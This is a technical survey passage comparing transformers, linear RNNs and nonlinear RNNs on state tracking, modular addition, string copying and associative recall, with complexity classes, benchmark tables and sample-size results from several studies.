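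*The Automaton Underneath* (2026) traces this kind of failure to the term bₜ, which adds new content to the state. Tracking swaps does not require this term, because multiplication alone can rearrange the objects. Linear RNNs with the additive term fitted sequences of 32 updates but failed on longer ones. Models of the same width without the term learned the exact rule from the same data and applied it correctly to 512 updates, even for rearrangements of five objects.

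Another experiment started training from an exact solution in which the additive weights were zero. Training increased these weights and destroyed the network's ability to handle longer sequences. The additive term caused this harm, but it was not responsible for the fit to the data. A test that the researchers had specified in advance contradicted the obvious explanation that the network had found an easier way to fit the data through this term. Language models cannot simply drop the term, because a linear RNN uses it to store new information.

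### What nonlinear recurrence adds, and its price

Swaps alone give no reason to prefer a nonlinear RNN, since a linear RNN can track them with at most about three times the circuit depth of a transformer. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill and colleagues identify harder problems that do seem to require nonlinearity. They place the architectures in a sequence of classes, each of which contains the previous one:

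| Class | What defines it | Architecture |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | constant depth, threshold gates | transformers, Mamba |
| NC1 | logarithmic depth, two inputs per gate | linear RNNs that permute and scale their state |
| PNC1 | logarithmic depth, gates that add and multiply whole numbers, then a check whether the result is positive | DeltaNet, RWKV-7 |
| L | memory that grows with the logarithm of the input | nonlinear RNNs, logarithmic precision |
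| P | time that grows polynomially with the input | nonlinear RNNs, polynomial precision |

Linear RNNs can solve only problems in the class PNC1. Four layers of DeltaNet, or of RWKV-7, another linear RNN, can solve one of the hardest problems in that class, multiplying a long sequence of 3 × 3 matrices. Nonlinear RNNs can solve some of the hardest problems in L, or in P if their numbers have enough digits. As with TC0 and NC1, nobody has proved that these classes differ.

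One of the hardest problems in L is to follow arrows through a graph. Each node has at most one outgoing arrow, and the input lists the arrows in order of their starting nodes. From node 2, the list 1→4, 2→3, 3→6, 5→7 leads to node 3 and then to node 6. A nonlinear RNN only has to store the current node and, when it reads an arrow that starts there, replace it with the node the arrow points to. But the number of possible nodes grows with the input, so a fixed number of states is not enough.

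In experiments with graphs of up to 100 nodes, all the architectures learned this task well. On graphs of up to 300 nodes, the nonlinear RNN remained nearly perfect, while the transformer, Mamba, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 became much worse. On matrix multiplication, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 performed about as well as the nonlinear RNN, and the transformer and Mamba did poorly. The extra ability probably requires circuits 16 to 20 times deeper at current context lengths, according to the earlier estimates, even when the task is only to track five cups.

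### Four kinds of variable update

Most research on state tracking uses rearrangements of five objects, but much code only assigns new values. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* therefore uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem to distinguish four levels of difficulty, each of which includes the ones before it. Write-once systems break up into switches that can change only once, and overwriting systems break up into rewritable memories. Self-increments add counters that wrap around, and swaps add the parts that make rearrangements of five objects so difficult to track. The table shows the share of systems at each level that each architecture can track at any length.

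| | Write once | Overwrite | Self-increment | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of code | `let x = 4` | `x = 2` | `x = x + 3` | `x, y = y, x` |
| Softmax transformer, higher precision only inside attention | all | some | not all | not all |
| Hard-attention transformer, logarithmic precision | all | all | all | not all, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Gated DeltaNet, β from 0 to 1 | all | all | at least some | unknown |
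| Gated DeltaNet, β from 0 to 2 | all | all | all | all |

Which systems softmax transformers can track depends on their arithmetic. With a fixed number of bits everywhere, they can track write-once systems and little or nothing more, depending on how they round sums. With higher precision inside attention, they can track the same systems as C-RASP, which include only some of those at the overwriting level. With logarithmic precision throughout, they cannot track systems beyond the self-increment level unless TC0 equals NC1, and it is unknown whether they can track every system at that level.

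The hard-attention transformer in the table is an idealised model that divides its attention equally among the highest-scoring positions. To add numbers modulo a prime p, it counts how often each number from 0 to p − 1 has occurred, reduces each count modulo p, and combines the results, which takes eight layers. To follow overwriting, it uses position to find the most recent write. Real softmax attention can only approximate this as inputs grow.

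### How rounding makes parity possible

The table appears to contradict Grazzi and colleagues' theorem. Parity is a self-increment modulo 2, and with β between 0 and 1, Gated DeltaNet's transitions have only non-negative eigenvalues. Yet *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives a version of this network that computes parity at every length. This version represents numbers as multiples of 1/25 and rounds after each multiplication. For each 1 in the input, k is (−3, 4)/5 and β is 1, so the transition matrix has rows (16, 12)/25 and (12, 9)/25.

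Suppose the state is (9, 8), measured in units of 1/25. The four products are 5.76, 3.84, 4.32 and 2.88, which round to 6, 4, 4 and 3. The new state is (6 + 4, 4 + 3) = (10, 7). The next products are 6.4, 3.36, 4.8 and 2.52, which round to 6, 3, 5 and 3 and return the state to (9, 8). Each 1 in the input moves the network from one state to the other, and the difference between the two entries, 1 or 3, gives the parity.

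With exact arithmetic, (9, 8) would move to (9.6, 7.2) and stay there. The impossibility proof assumes exact multiplication, so both results are correct under their own assumptions. The researchers developed the numerical example with Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and also found a similar one that rounds to two decimal places. Such a mechanism depends on particular numbers and a particular way of rounding, and neither example shows that training would produce it.

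A network can also compute parity without rounding if each token applies two matrices in succession. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1) each have 1 as their only eigenvalue. But their product has complex eigenvalues and returns every state to its starting point after six applications, so a network can determine whether the number of steps is even or odd. This is consistent with Grazzi and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the eigenvalues of the whole transition.

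### From 256 updates to 64,000

StateBench, the benchmark that accompanies the hierarchy, turns each source problem into four versions. Each source problem mixes swaps with assignments of new values. The easier versions replace each swap with an increment, a new value or the variable's initial value. The number of variables and the positions of the updates stay the same, so differences in accuracy should come from the kind of update. In the multiple-choice format, a model chooses from five final states, one of which is correct.

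The 275-million-parameter models described earlier were trained from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 updates. On increments, Gated DeltaNet was perfect up to 64,000 updates with either range of β, and hybrids were nearly perfect. Transformers did not generalise beyond the training lengths. On swaps, transformers did not fully learn the task even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet did, but with β between 0 and 1 it began to fail as soon as the sequences became longer. With the larger range of β, it worked up to about ten times the training length.

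Several of these results don't match the theory. Transformers can express every write-once system at any length, yet they failed even on that version when inputs were long. Gated DeltaNet with the larger range can express swaps at any length, but trained models lost track after a few thousand. Most surprisingly, it succeeded on increments with the smaller range. The rounding example shows that some periodic behaviour is possible, but it doesn't show that these networks use rounding. Nobody knows whether the architecture can express every system at that level.

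Sensitivity explains some of the differences. In StateBench, sensitivity is the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final answer. Its median is 0.08 for the write-once and overwriting versions and about 0.75 for increments and swaps. Models made more mistakes on the more sensitive swap problems. But Gated DeltaNet was perfect on increments, which are just as sensitive as swaps, so sensitivity cannot explain all of the differences. Training on the less sensitive problems first made almost no difference, apart from a small benefit for transformers with RoPE.

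### Pretrained and frontier models

Models trained on ordinary text did much worse than those trained directly on StateBench. The comparison included the seven-billion-parameter models Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, as well as smaller transformers, linear RNNs and hybrids. Each problem appeared in six formats, such as program code, spreadsheet cells, painted cubes and people moving between rooms, and each model's score came from its best format.

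Almost all the models did well on write-once problems. On overwriting, the two seven-billion-parameter models reached only about 90%, and accuracy fell as the inputs grew. On swaps, every model was at chance at every length, including Olmo Hybrid, whose recurrent layers can express swaps. Ordinary pretraining apparently did not teach it to use that ability here. Format also had a large effect. Small models that were almost perfect on write-once problems in one format were close to chance when the same updates appeared as changes to spreadsheet cells.

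Claude Opus 5.5 and the other frontier models that did well at overwriting had to write the final state instead of choosing it from five options. On increments and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Reasoning models can write out intermediate steps, so the TC0 limit on a single pass doesn't explain these failures by itself.

Some evidence suggests that the harder levels matter for real programs. In CruxEval, a set of short Python functions with known outputs, many examples have very low sensitivity and many others have very high sensitivity. High sensitivity is typical of increments and swaps, but it doesn't prove that a program contains them.

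### Learning from code traces, and actions the model cannot see

Standard tests of state tracking give the correct state after every update during training, but code rarely shows the full state. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore turns the task into Python sessions in which commands rearrange five variables and occasional print statements reveal some of their values. The models were trained to predict the next token, as language models are.

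Siems and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer, on sessions of 64 commands. The model quickly lost the ability to follow swaps as the gaps between print statements grew from one command to four, and it did not learn arbitrary rearrangements at all. They also trained models of about 280 million parameters from scratch, starting with 8 commands and a print after each one, and ending with 64 commands and a print after every eight. DeltaNet with the larger range of β learned the task in all five runs and kept working on longer sessions with wider gaps. Neither DeltaNet with the smaller range nor a transformer did.

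The successful DeltaNet appears to use the swap matrix described above. Of its 144 recurrent heads (eight in each of 18 layers), only one had a β consistently close to 2. Siems and colleagues then reduced the range of β in each head of that layer, one at a time. The model's accuracy fell substantially when they did this to that head and stayed the same when they did it to any of the others.

In these sessions, every command is visible. Real programs also contain lines such as `if random() < 0.5: a, b = b, a`, where a reader cannot tell whether the swap happened. A model then has to keep a probability for each possible state. When a later print statement rules out some states, the model must set their probabilities to zero and divide the others by their sum so that they add up to 1. A linear update cannot do this division because the sum depends on the model's current state.

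A linear RNN could postpone the division until it reads out the answer, but its stored numbers may then shrink until they round to zero. Suppose there are three states with probabilities (0, ½, ½). A hidden action moves half of the probability of the second and third states to the first, which gives (½, ¼, ¼). A print statement then rules out the first state. The correct probabilities are again (0, ½, ½), but the linear RNN stores (0, ¼, ¼). Each repetition halves the stored numbers, and after about 150 repetitions they round to zero even in 32-bit arithmetic. A nonlinear RNN can avoid this by rescaling at every step.

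Storing a probability for every arrangement also takes a lot of space, since ten variables have 3.6 million arrangements. A table with the probability that each position holds each value needs only 100 entries. It also lets a linear RNN write a 1 whenever a print statement confirms an entry. This works if the program regularly prints every variable. But suppose the program repeatedly swaps the second and third variables with probability one half and then prints only the second, which holds its original value every time. The third must also hold its original value, yet its entry in the table falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

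Siems and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of a real limitation, but their argument covers only these two ways of storing probabilities, and they report no experiments comparing trained linear and nonlinear RNNs on hidden actions. At finite precision the number of possible tables is finite, so a linear RNN could in principle treat each table as a separate state and track it exactly. For ten variables and probabilities rounded to ten levels, this would take about 10⁸¹ states. The problem disappears when a statement reveals the whole state, because the network can then erase its memory and start again from a known state.

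## Modular addition: how much data each architecture needs

Adding numbers modulo m is a simple kind of state tracking in which the state is one of m possible totals and the order of the updates doesn't matter. Transformers and recurrent networks can both express the task for strings of limited length, but they may need very different amounts of data to learn it. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how much data each network needs. They tested the networks on new strings of the same lengths as the training strings, so their main results concern learnability rather than extrapolation.

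### Searching for the smallest training set

The minimal sample size, written N*, is the smallest number of different training strings from which a network learns the task. To find it, Ebrahimi and colleagues started with the largest training set available, up to 16 million strings. If a network learned from that, they tried a set a thousand times smaller, and later narrowed the range by repeated halving. At each size, they trained up to 15 networks, using three learning rates and five random starts, for at most 250,000 steps. A size was sufficient if at least one network brought the loss on held-out strings below 0.0001. The study took more than 200,000 training runs.

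Two of the networks are the six-layer transformer and the one-layer LSTM whose weights and memory the first section compared. The third, a Dense-SSM, is a linear RNN with the update hₜ = A(xₜ)hₜ₋₁, so it effectively has one 256 × 256 matrix for each digit. It lacks the additive term that kept the linear RNNs in *The Automaton Underneath* from learning exact rules.

The modulus ranged from 2 (parity) to 100, and the maximum string length from 5 to 30. Each network was trained with three kinds of supervision: the answer alone, running totals written after the whole string (ordinary chain of thought), and a running total at each digit (the aligned format). String lengths followed three distributions. In the "fixed" distribution, all strings had the maximum length. In the "uniform" distribution, every length from 2 to the maximum was equally likely. The "short-to-long" distribution started with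 the shortest strings and used all the strings of each length before moving to the next.

The table gives N* for addition modulo 5 with uniform lengths. A dash means the network did not learn the task even from the largest training set.

| Supervision | Network | Up to 5 digits | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | Transformer | 2,600 | – | – | – |
| | LSTM | 387 | 707 | – | – |
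| | Dense-SSM | 118 | 285 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Totals written afterwards | Transformer | 148 | 1,100 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| | LSTM | 2,000 | 28,400 | 68,100 | 2.1 million |
| | Dense-SSM | 1,500 | 19,500 | – | – |
| Total at each digit | Transformer | 671 | 14,500 | 2 million | – |
| | LSTM | 153 | 107 | 80 | 47 |
| | Dense-SSM | 24 | 17 | 10 | 10 |

### The same totals in a different place

For strings of up to 20 digits, the transformer needed about 1,700 examples when it wrote the running totals after the whole string, and 2 million when it gave each total as the digit arrived (the aligned format). The labels are the same in both formats, but in the aligned format the transformer can't read back its earlier totals, so it has to compute the twentieth total from all twenty digits in one pass.

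The recurrent networks, by contrast, needed fewer examples when a total was written at each digit. The LSTM needed 80 examples in this aligned format and 68,100 when the totals were written afterwards. Writing the totals afterwards tests recall as well as addition, because the state has to hold the entire string or all the totals. The Dense-SSM learned from ten examples in the aligned format but never learned to write the totals afterwards for strings of up to 20 digits.

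When the training data gave the running total at each digit, the recurrent networks needed fewer examples if the strings were longer. On strings of fixed length, the Dense-SSM needed 18 strings of five digits (90 labelled steps) but only six strings of 30 digits (180 labelled steps). Addition modulo 5 has 25 cases to learn (five totals times five digits), so 180 steps include each case about seven times on average. The network seems to learn from individual steps, and a longer string contains more of them.

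When the training data contained only answers, the transformer needed 2,600 examples to learn strings of two to five digits. Only 3,900 such strings exist, so it came close to memorising them. The two recurrent networks did much better, although neither learned a modulus of 75 or 100 from answers alone.

Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that the transformer's need for data grows much faster than a recurrent network's as the strings get longer and the number of states increases. Their results support this for two training formats, answers alone and a total at each digit, but not for totals written afterwards, where the transformer needed the least data. When each network uses its best format, the transformer needs more examples than the LSTM at modulus 5 and lengths up to 30 (1,700 versus 47), but fewer at modulus 100 (19,100 versus 28,500). The Dense-SSM needs 6,000 at modulus 100.

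### One rule or a separate rule for each length

The transformer learned to write totals for strings of one fixed length from remarkably few examples: 33 for five digits, 30 for ten and 34 for thirty. Mixing the lengths made the task much harder. To measure this effect, Ebrahimi and colleagues define the sharing factor κ:

κ = (N*₂ + N*₃ + … + N*_L) / N*_joint

N*ₙ is the number of examples that a network needs if it trains only on strings of length n, and N*_joint is the number that a single network needs for all lengths from 2 to L. If each length from 2 to 10 takes the transformer about 32 examples, nine separate networks need about 290 in total. One network for all nine lengths needs about 1,100, so κ is roughly 290/1,100, or 0.26. The reported value is 0.28. (The small difference is no surprise, since the criterion for κ was perfect accuracy on held-out strings rather than a low loss.)

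If κ is near 1, examples of one length probably don't help the network learn the others. If κ is well above 1, they do help, which suggests that the network applies a common rule. If κ is below 1, the lengths interfere with each other, and training a separate network for each takes less data.

| Supervision, modulo 5 | Transformer | LSTM | Dense-SSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.82 | 21.09 | 35.13 |
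| Totals written afterwards | 0.28 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| Total at each digit | 1.12 | 4.10 | 9.83 |

The LSTM's 21.09 reflects how much the shorter strings helped it learn long ones. Trained on answers alone, it needed 5,900 examples to learn ten-digit strings by themselves, but only 707 to learn all lengths from 2 to 10. This is presumably because the network can work out the rule from two or three digits and then keep applying it.

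The lowest value, 0.28, occurs in the format that suits the transformer best. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that solutions for different lengths compete for the network's capacity. A more specific explanation, which they did not test, may be the layout of the text. If the totals directly follow the digits, then after token 12 the transformer next needs the third digit of a ten-digit string but the fifth digit of an eight-digit string. For a single length, it can always look back by the same number of tokens, but that number is wrong for every other length.

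The values for the aligned format are harder to interpret because a ten-digit string in that format also contains the correct totals for its first two digits, its first three, and so on. Even a network without a shared rule could therefore need fewer examples for all lengths together than for each one separately. The answer-only format has no such overlap, so its values of 21 and 35 are better evidence of a shared rule.

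The short-to-long training sets support the same conclusion without the need to calculate a ratio. The transformer needed 824 examples to learn parity on strings of up to ten symbols with totals written afterwards. There are 1,020 binary strings of two to nine symbols, or 816 if a fifth of them go to validation, so the transformer went through nearly every shorter string and succeeded only when ten-symbol strings began to appear. For addition modulo 5, it needed 2.4 million examples, which is again about the number of shorter strings. The Dense-SSM, trained on answers alone, needed 163 examples to add up to 30 digits modulo 5, and none of those examples had more than four digits. Starting with short strings helped the LSTM with parity, but for addition modulo 5 it raised the number of examples needed for lengths up to ten from 707 to 22,700.

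### Sharing and length generalisation

The sharing factor is calculated only from training lengths, yet it matches the results on longer strings. The four combinations of network and format with factors of 4 or more generalised to twice the training length, while the other five, with factors near or below 1, did not.

Part of this agreement follows almost from the definition of κ. If a rule learned from short strings already works on long ones, the long ones require no further examples, and κ is high. But a high κ doesn't imply that the rule works beyond the training lengths, because a network can share a mechanism across all of those lengths that fails on longer strings. Mamba-2's counter, which levels off at around 100, is an example. A correlation over nine combinations also can't show that sharing causes generalisation, since both may result from the same update rule. Testing for a cause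 would require changing the amount of sharing while keeping the architecture and format the same.

One comparison changed only the lengths in the training data. The Dense-SSM learned addition modulo 5 from answers alone on strings of exactly ten digits, but did no better than chance on strings of twenty. After training on lengths from 2 to 10, it was perfect at twenty. So a recurrent architecture doesn't guarantee that a network will learn a general rule. For example, a network could add 0.1 too much at every digit and subtract 1 at the end. Its answer would be correct for ten digits, but for twenty the surplus would be 2 and the answer would be off by 1. Training on varied lengths rules out such solutions.

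### Six layers against one

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested a smaller LSTM, with a width of 256 instead of 768 and a ninth as many weights in its layer. With up to 30 digits and a total modulo 5 at each digit, it needed 54 examples, close to the 47 needed by the larger LSTM, which has as many weights as the transformer. The transformer didn't learn this task at all, so the LSTM's advantage here can't come from having more parameters.

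The number of layers matters more for the transformer, at least in the aligned format, where a total is written at each digit. In that format, with lengths up to ten, a two-layer transformer needed 40,900 examples and a six-layer one needed 14,500. With totals written afterwards and lengths up to 30, they needed 2,000 and 1,700. A transformer with more than six layers might therefore narrow the gap in the aligned format, but the study did not test one.

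The Dense-SSM is harder to match in parameter count. If the function that produces its matrices is fully general, that function has 16.8 million weights, over three times as many as the transformer's layers. The extra weights may partly explain the Dense-SSM's lead over the LSTM.

Sharing factors followed a similar pattern in transformers built like Llama 3 and Pythia, with rotary positional encodings and the same depth and width, and on a second task, which was to combine rearrangements of five objects. On that task, Mamba also learned largely separate solutions for each length, though to a lesser extent than the transformer.

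The search procedure stops if a network fails on the largest training set. With 16 million strings, 250,000 steps cover the data only once, so a network that would have learned from repeated passes through a smaller set gets a dash. Chance also affects the results. With modulus 3, answers alone and up to five digits, the complete uniform and short-to-long sets contain the same strings, yet the transformer succeeded on one and failed on the other. These effects could explain small differences, but not differences of a hundredfold or more.

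Other groups have found the same broad pattern. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026), a transformer learned parity and addition modulo 6 at the training length but failed on longer sequences. On rearrangements of three objects, it fitted the training sequences but failed even on new ones of the same kind. Two recurrent networks whose updates depend on the current state worked on all three tasks up to length 1,000. More parameters don't necessarily remove the difference, since the transformer that failed on the code traces of Siems and colleagues had about 280 million.

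### Switches scattered over an image

In all these experiments, the updates arrive as separate tokens in the right order, whereas in an image a network first has to find them. Madan, Haresh and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on the addition study, test the image case in *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning*. Their images contain switches scattered over a canvas of 1,200 × 800 pixels and joined by arrows. One task is to determine whether the number of pressed switches is odd or even. In another, an unpressed switch moves a marker one step around a ring of three positions, and a pressed switch reverses the direction of later moves. Starting from position 0, the sequence unpressed, unpressed, pressed, unpressed leads to positions 1, 2, 2 and 1.

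Madan and colleagues built a recurrent model around a four-layer LSTM. At each step, the model receives only a small, sharp crop of the image and a larger, blurrier one around the same point, then chooses where to move next. They trained it on 50,000 example paths for each task, with 2 to 10 switches per image and a label for whatever switch was in view. It remained highly accurate on images with up to 20 switches, even though an answer counted as wrong if the model had missed a switch. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a pretrained transformer for images and text, received the full image and learned to write out the positions it should examine. It did well within the training range but declined sharply beyond it.

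These two models differ in far more than recurrence, so the controlled comparisons are more informative. When the same LSTM received the full sharp image at every step, with or without the small crops, it also failed on images with more switches. Recurrence is therefore not enough if the network can take in all the switches at once and learn a shortcut. In the other comparison, every architecture received the same sequence of crops for the ring task, and only the nonlinear recurrent networks generalised. A transformer, Mamba and xLSTM (which Madan and colleagues class as linear) did not.

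The order reversed on a recall task in which the models had to decide whether an image contained a red L among red Ts and green Ls, with more distracting letters than in training. Qwen2.5-VL-3B clearly beat the recurrent model, as expected if the letters can be checked in parallel.

Madan and colleagues conclude that recurrence and local vision are both necessary for generalisation in visual state tracking, and together sufficient. This is a strong claim, given that they tested a handful of architectures at twice the training range. Local crops also helped a transformer, Qwen, in their more realistic task of finding where a curve crosses zero in a plot. Qwen was trained on curves with at most six crossings. On curves with seven to ten, adding sharp crops to the full image raised its accuracy from 33% to 67%, though Madan and colleagues note that this was only a moderate extrapolation. They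 expect recurrence to reduce the amount of training data needed for vision too, but did not measure this.

Recurrence can also be added to a pretrained transformer. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) describes a model that follows a hidden ball through swaps in a video. Its stored keys and values become a recurrent memory, so the attention layers can update the ball's position over time without writing it out as text. Without this recurrence, each swap requires another attention layer. The ability to follow longer sequences appeared suddenly in the recurrent model.

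## Copying a string: the cost of a fixed-size memory

The tasks on which recurrent networks did well in earlier sections need only a small state, such as one bit for parity or the arrangement of five cups. In copying, by contrast, a model reads a string and a marker, then has to reproduce the whole string from the beginning, so it can't discard anything. A transformer keeps the keys and values for every token and only needs to find the right place in the string, but a recurrent network must fit the whole string into its fixed-size state before it writes the first letter.

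### A counting argument

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove that a recurrent network with too small a state must fail on most strings. Once the network has read the marker, its state determines the first letter it writes. That letter and the state determine the next state, which determines the second letter, and so on to the end. Each state therefore leads to exactly one output. A network with |S| possible states can write at most |S| different strings, but an alphabet of D letters has Dᴸ strings of length L, so

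share of strings copied correctly ≤ |S|/Dᴸ

There are about 2⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible strings of 1,000 letters from A to Z, because log₂ 26 is about 4.70, so a recurrent network needs about 4,700 bits of state to copy them all. With 4,690 bits, it can copy fewer than one string in a thousand. With 4,600 bits, it can copy fewer than one in 10³⁰. The update rule, the number of weights and the computation per letter don't change this limit, because only the state carries information from the string to the copy. The limit doesn't apply to transformers, because their memory grows with the string.

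In practice the bound is easy to satisfy. Storing 4,700 bits takes about 147 numbers of 32 bits each, and most recurrent networks have far more memory than that.

### Copying by matching fragments

Jelassi and colleagues also construct a two-layer transformer that copies. It finds the last n symbols it has written in the original string, then writes whatever came next there. For the word TRAMCAR and n = 2, it works as follows:

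1. In the first layer, several heads average over short windows: the latest symbol, the latest two, the latest three. The differences between these averages reveal the individual symbols. For example, twice the average of the latest two, minus the latest, gives the one before it.
2. Each position now has a key made of the two symbols before it and a value made of its own symbol. The M in TRAMCAR has the key RA and the value M. Each position also has a query made of the latest two symbols.
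3. In the second layer, one head compares the current query with every key. After the model has written TRA, the query is RA, which matches the key of M. If the scores are scaled up enough, almost all the attention goes to that position, and the model writes M.

The first n symbols of the copy have too few symbols before them to match, so the network finds them by their distance from the start marker. After that, the second layer doesn't use positions, so the same procedure works wherever the match lies. The procedure requires the model to read its own output. The encoder that failed to duplicate strings in the fifteen-task study could not do this.

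The method breaks when a fragment repeats. With n = 1, the query after TRA is A, which is followed by M in one place and R in another, so the attention splits between the two. Longer fragments make repeats rare. A random string of length L has about L²/2 pairs of positions, and the fragments at any two positions are identical with probability 1/Dⁿ, so the chance of any repeat is below L²/Dⁿ. For 1,000 letters, this bound is 8% with n = 5 and 0.3% with n = 6. With n = 10, the chance stays below 1% even for a million letters.

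At a given risk, each symbol added to the match multiplies the length that the network can copy by √26, or about 5. This length therefore grows exponentially with n, while the width of the network grows only in proportion to n. The method works less well on real text than on random letters, because whole sentences can occur twice with different continuations.

### From 50 letters to 1,000

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters. They also trained an LSTM, which had only about 40 million parameters because they could not train a larger one. On strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed about a hundred times as many examples as the transformers, and the LSTM didn't learn the task. On strings of up to 30 letters, Mamba needed only ten times as many examples as the transformers, and the LSTM needed a hundred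 times as many.

The extrapolation test used models trained on strings of up to 50 letters until they copied them perfectly. On longer strings, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost immediately. The transformers declined more slowly, at a rate that depended on the positional encoding. RoPE did much worse than ALiBi or no encoding. "Hard-ALiBi", the encoding from the theoretical construction, did best. It makes some heads attend only to the last few tokens and lets the others attend to everything without positional information. Its accuracy remained almost perfect up to 1,000 letters, twenty times the maximum training length.

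A copy counted as correct only if every letter was right. This is harsh on long strings, because a model that gets each letter right 99% of the time would copy 37% of 100-letter strings and almost no 1,000-letter strings. The recurrent networks may therefore have copied parts of the longer strings.

The counting argument cannot explain their failure. The LSTM had four layers of width 1,024 and two state vectors per layer, so its state contained 8,192 numbers. At 32 bits each, these could store about 55,000 letters, but the LSTM failed on strings not much longer than 50 letters. Jelassi and colleagues note that a network with enough memory for its input may still not learn to use that memory.

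The transformer seems to have learned the matching procedure. When the researchers inserted a second copy of a fragment into the test strings, accuracy hardly changed for fragments of up to four letters but fell for fragments of five or more. The Hard-ALiBi transformer's accuracy was also close to that of an ideal program that matches the last five letters.

Mamba may have needed more examples partly because of its layout and tuning. The model had the same deep, narrow layout that copied badly in Okpekpe and Orvieto's comparison, and Jelassi and colleagues tried only three learning rates, although Mamba is sensitive to the learning rate. But layout and tuning don't explain why a Mamba model that copied 50 letters perfectly failed on slightly longer strings.

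Another pair of tasks isolates the effect of memory. In both, the model is given a string and a short fragment of it, and has to write what follows the fragment in the string. If the fragment is given after the string, a recurrent network must store the whole string, because any part of it might be needed. If the fragment is given first, the network can store just the fragment and look for a match as it reads the string. After training on strings of up to 30 tokens, Mamba and the LSTM did poorly on longer strings when the fragment came last, but perfectly when it came first. With the fragment first, they also beat the transformers with ALiBi or no positional encoding.

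### The phone book

Jelassi and colleagues next compared pretrained Pythia transformers with pretrained Mamba models, using sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters. Both were trained on the same text, the Pile, and Mamba was generally slightly better at predicting it. The researchers gave each model a list of made-up names and phone numbers, then asked for one person's number. Once the list had 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba.

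The missing information would have taken little space. Seventy ten-digit numbers contain about 2,300 bits, which fit in 73 numbers of 32 bits, and the names add a little more.

The smallest Pythia also beat the largest Mamba at repeating passages of ordinary text. Shuffling the words hurt both kinds of model, but it hurt Mamba more, and the largest Mamba copied no shuffled passages of 300 tokens correctly. Mamba's larger drop is expected if it stores a compressed version of the text, because shuffled words are harder to compress. The two families answered questions about short paragraphs about equally well, but Mamba's score fell faster as paragraphs grew longer.

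### Associative recall

Looking up a phone number is an example of associative recall, in which a model sees pairs of items and later must supply the second when given the first. After "A 4 B 3 C 6", for example, the query C should produce 6. Predicting ordinary text requires this too. If an article has mentioned an unfamiliar person by full name, a later use of the first name is enough to predict the surname.

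In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) measured how much such predictions matter. They picked out the tokens that complete a pair of words seen earlier in the same text but rarely in training. These tokens made up 6.4% of the Pile but accounted for 82% of the average difference in prediction quality between attention and the alternatives. The alternatives were mostly gated convolutions, which combine earlier tokens using weights that do not depend on the content. One of them, an early version of RWKV with 169 million parameters, had a perplexity of 5.7 on these tokens, compared with 2.2 for a transformer with 125 million. On all other tokens, RWKV was slightly better, at 12.3 against 12.5.

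This was surprising because such models had passed earlier tests of associative recall, which had a single query and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. The researchers therefore designed a harder test, multi-query associative recall, with several queries per input and a vocabulary of thousands of tokens. It has since become a standard test for linear RNNs.

*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, proved that the state of any recurrent model must grow in proportion to the input to solve this task. In its experiments, a larger state almost always improved recall within an architecture, but recall could differ considerably between architectures with states of the same size. The study also compared language models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the same text. Mamba came within a point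 of the transformer on common-sense questions, which have short inputs, but scored 13% to the transformer's 73% on FDA, a test of extracting facts from documents.

The number of layers also matters. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a single layer of Mamba could solve multi-query recall with 99% accuracy, while a single layer of attention scored 2%. Attention normally needs one layer to attach each token to the one before it and another to search for the match, as in the copying construction. A short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, can replace the first of these layers, and adding one raised the single attention layer's accuracy to 99%. They also found that DeltaNet, unlike Mamba, was as tolerant of different learning rates as a transformer.

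### How much a matrix state can hold

The simplest linear RNNs with a matrix state store a pair by adding the product of its value and key to the matrix. Reading with a query returns the sum of the stored values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with the query. If two keys have a dot product of 0.2, reading one value also returns a fifth of the other. As more pairs are added, this interference makes the right value harder to identify, long before the state runs out of bits.

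Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured this practical limit by training several linear RNNs directly on recall. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the networks could recall about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. This ratio changed little when the number of parameters varied from 0.27 million to 4.4 million and the state size stayed fixed. Each value was one of 4,096 tokens and so carried 12 bits, while 32 numbers of 32 bits each contain 1,024 bits. The practical limit is therefore far below the one from the counting argument, though it also grows in proportion to the state. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) uses a simplified model of Mamba to derive limits on the number of facts and the size of the vocabulary, and these limits closely match experiments.

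Even at this rate, one layer of a language model can store thousands of pairs. Each layer in Lindqvist and Orvieto's 340-million-parameter models has a state of about 130,000 numbers, which should be enough for roughly 3,600 pairs with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. When they trained a single DeltaNet layer of that size on inputs with 4,096 pairs, it recalled 3,442 of them.

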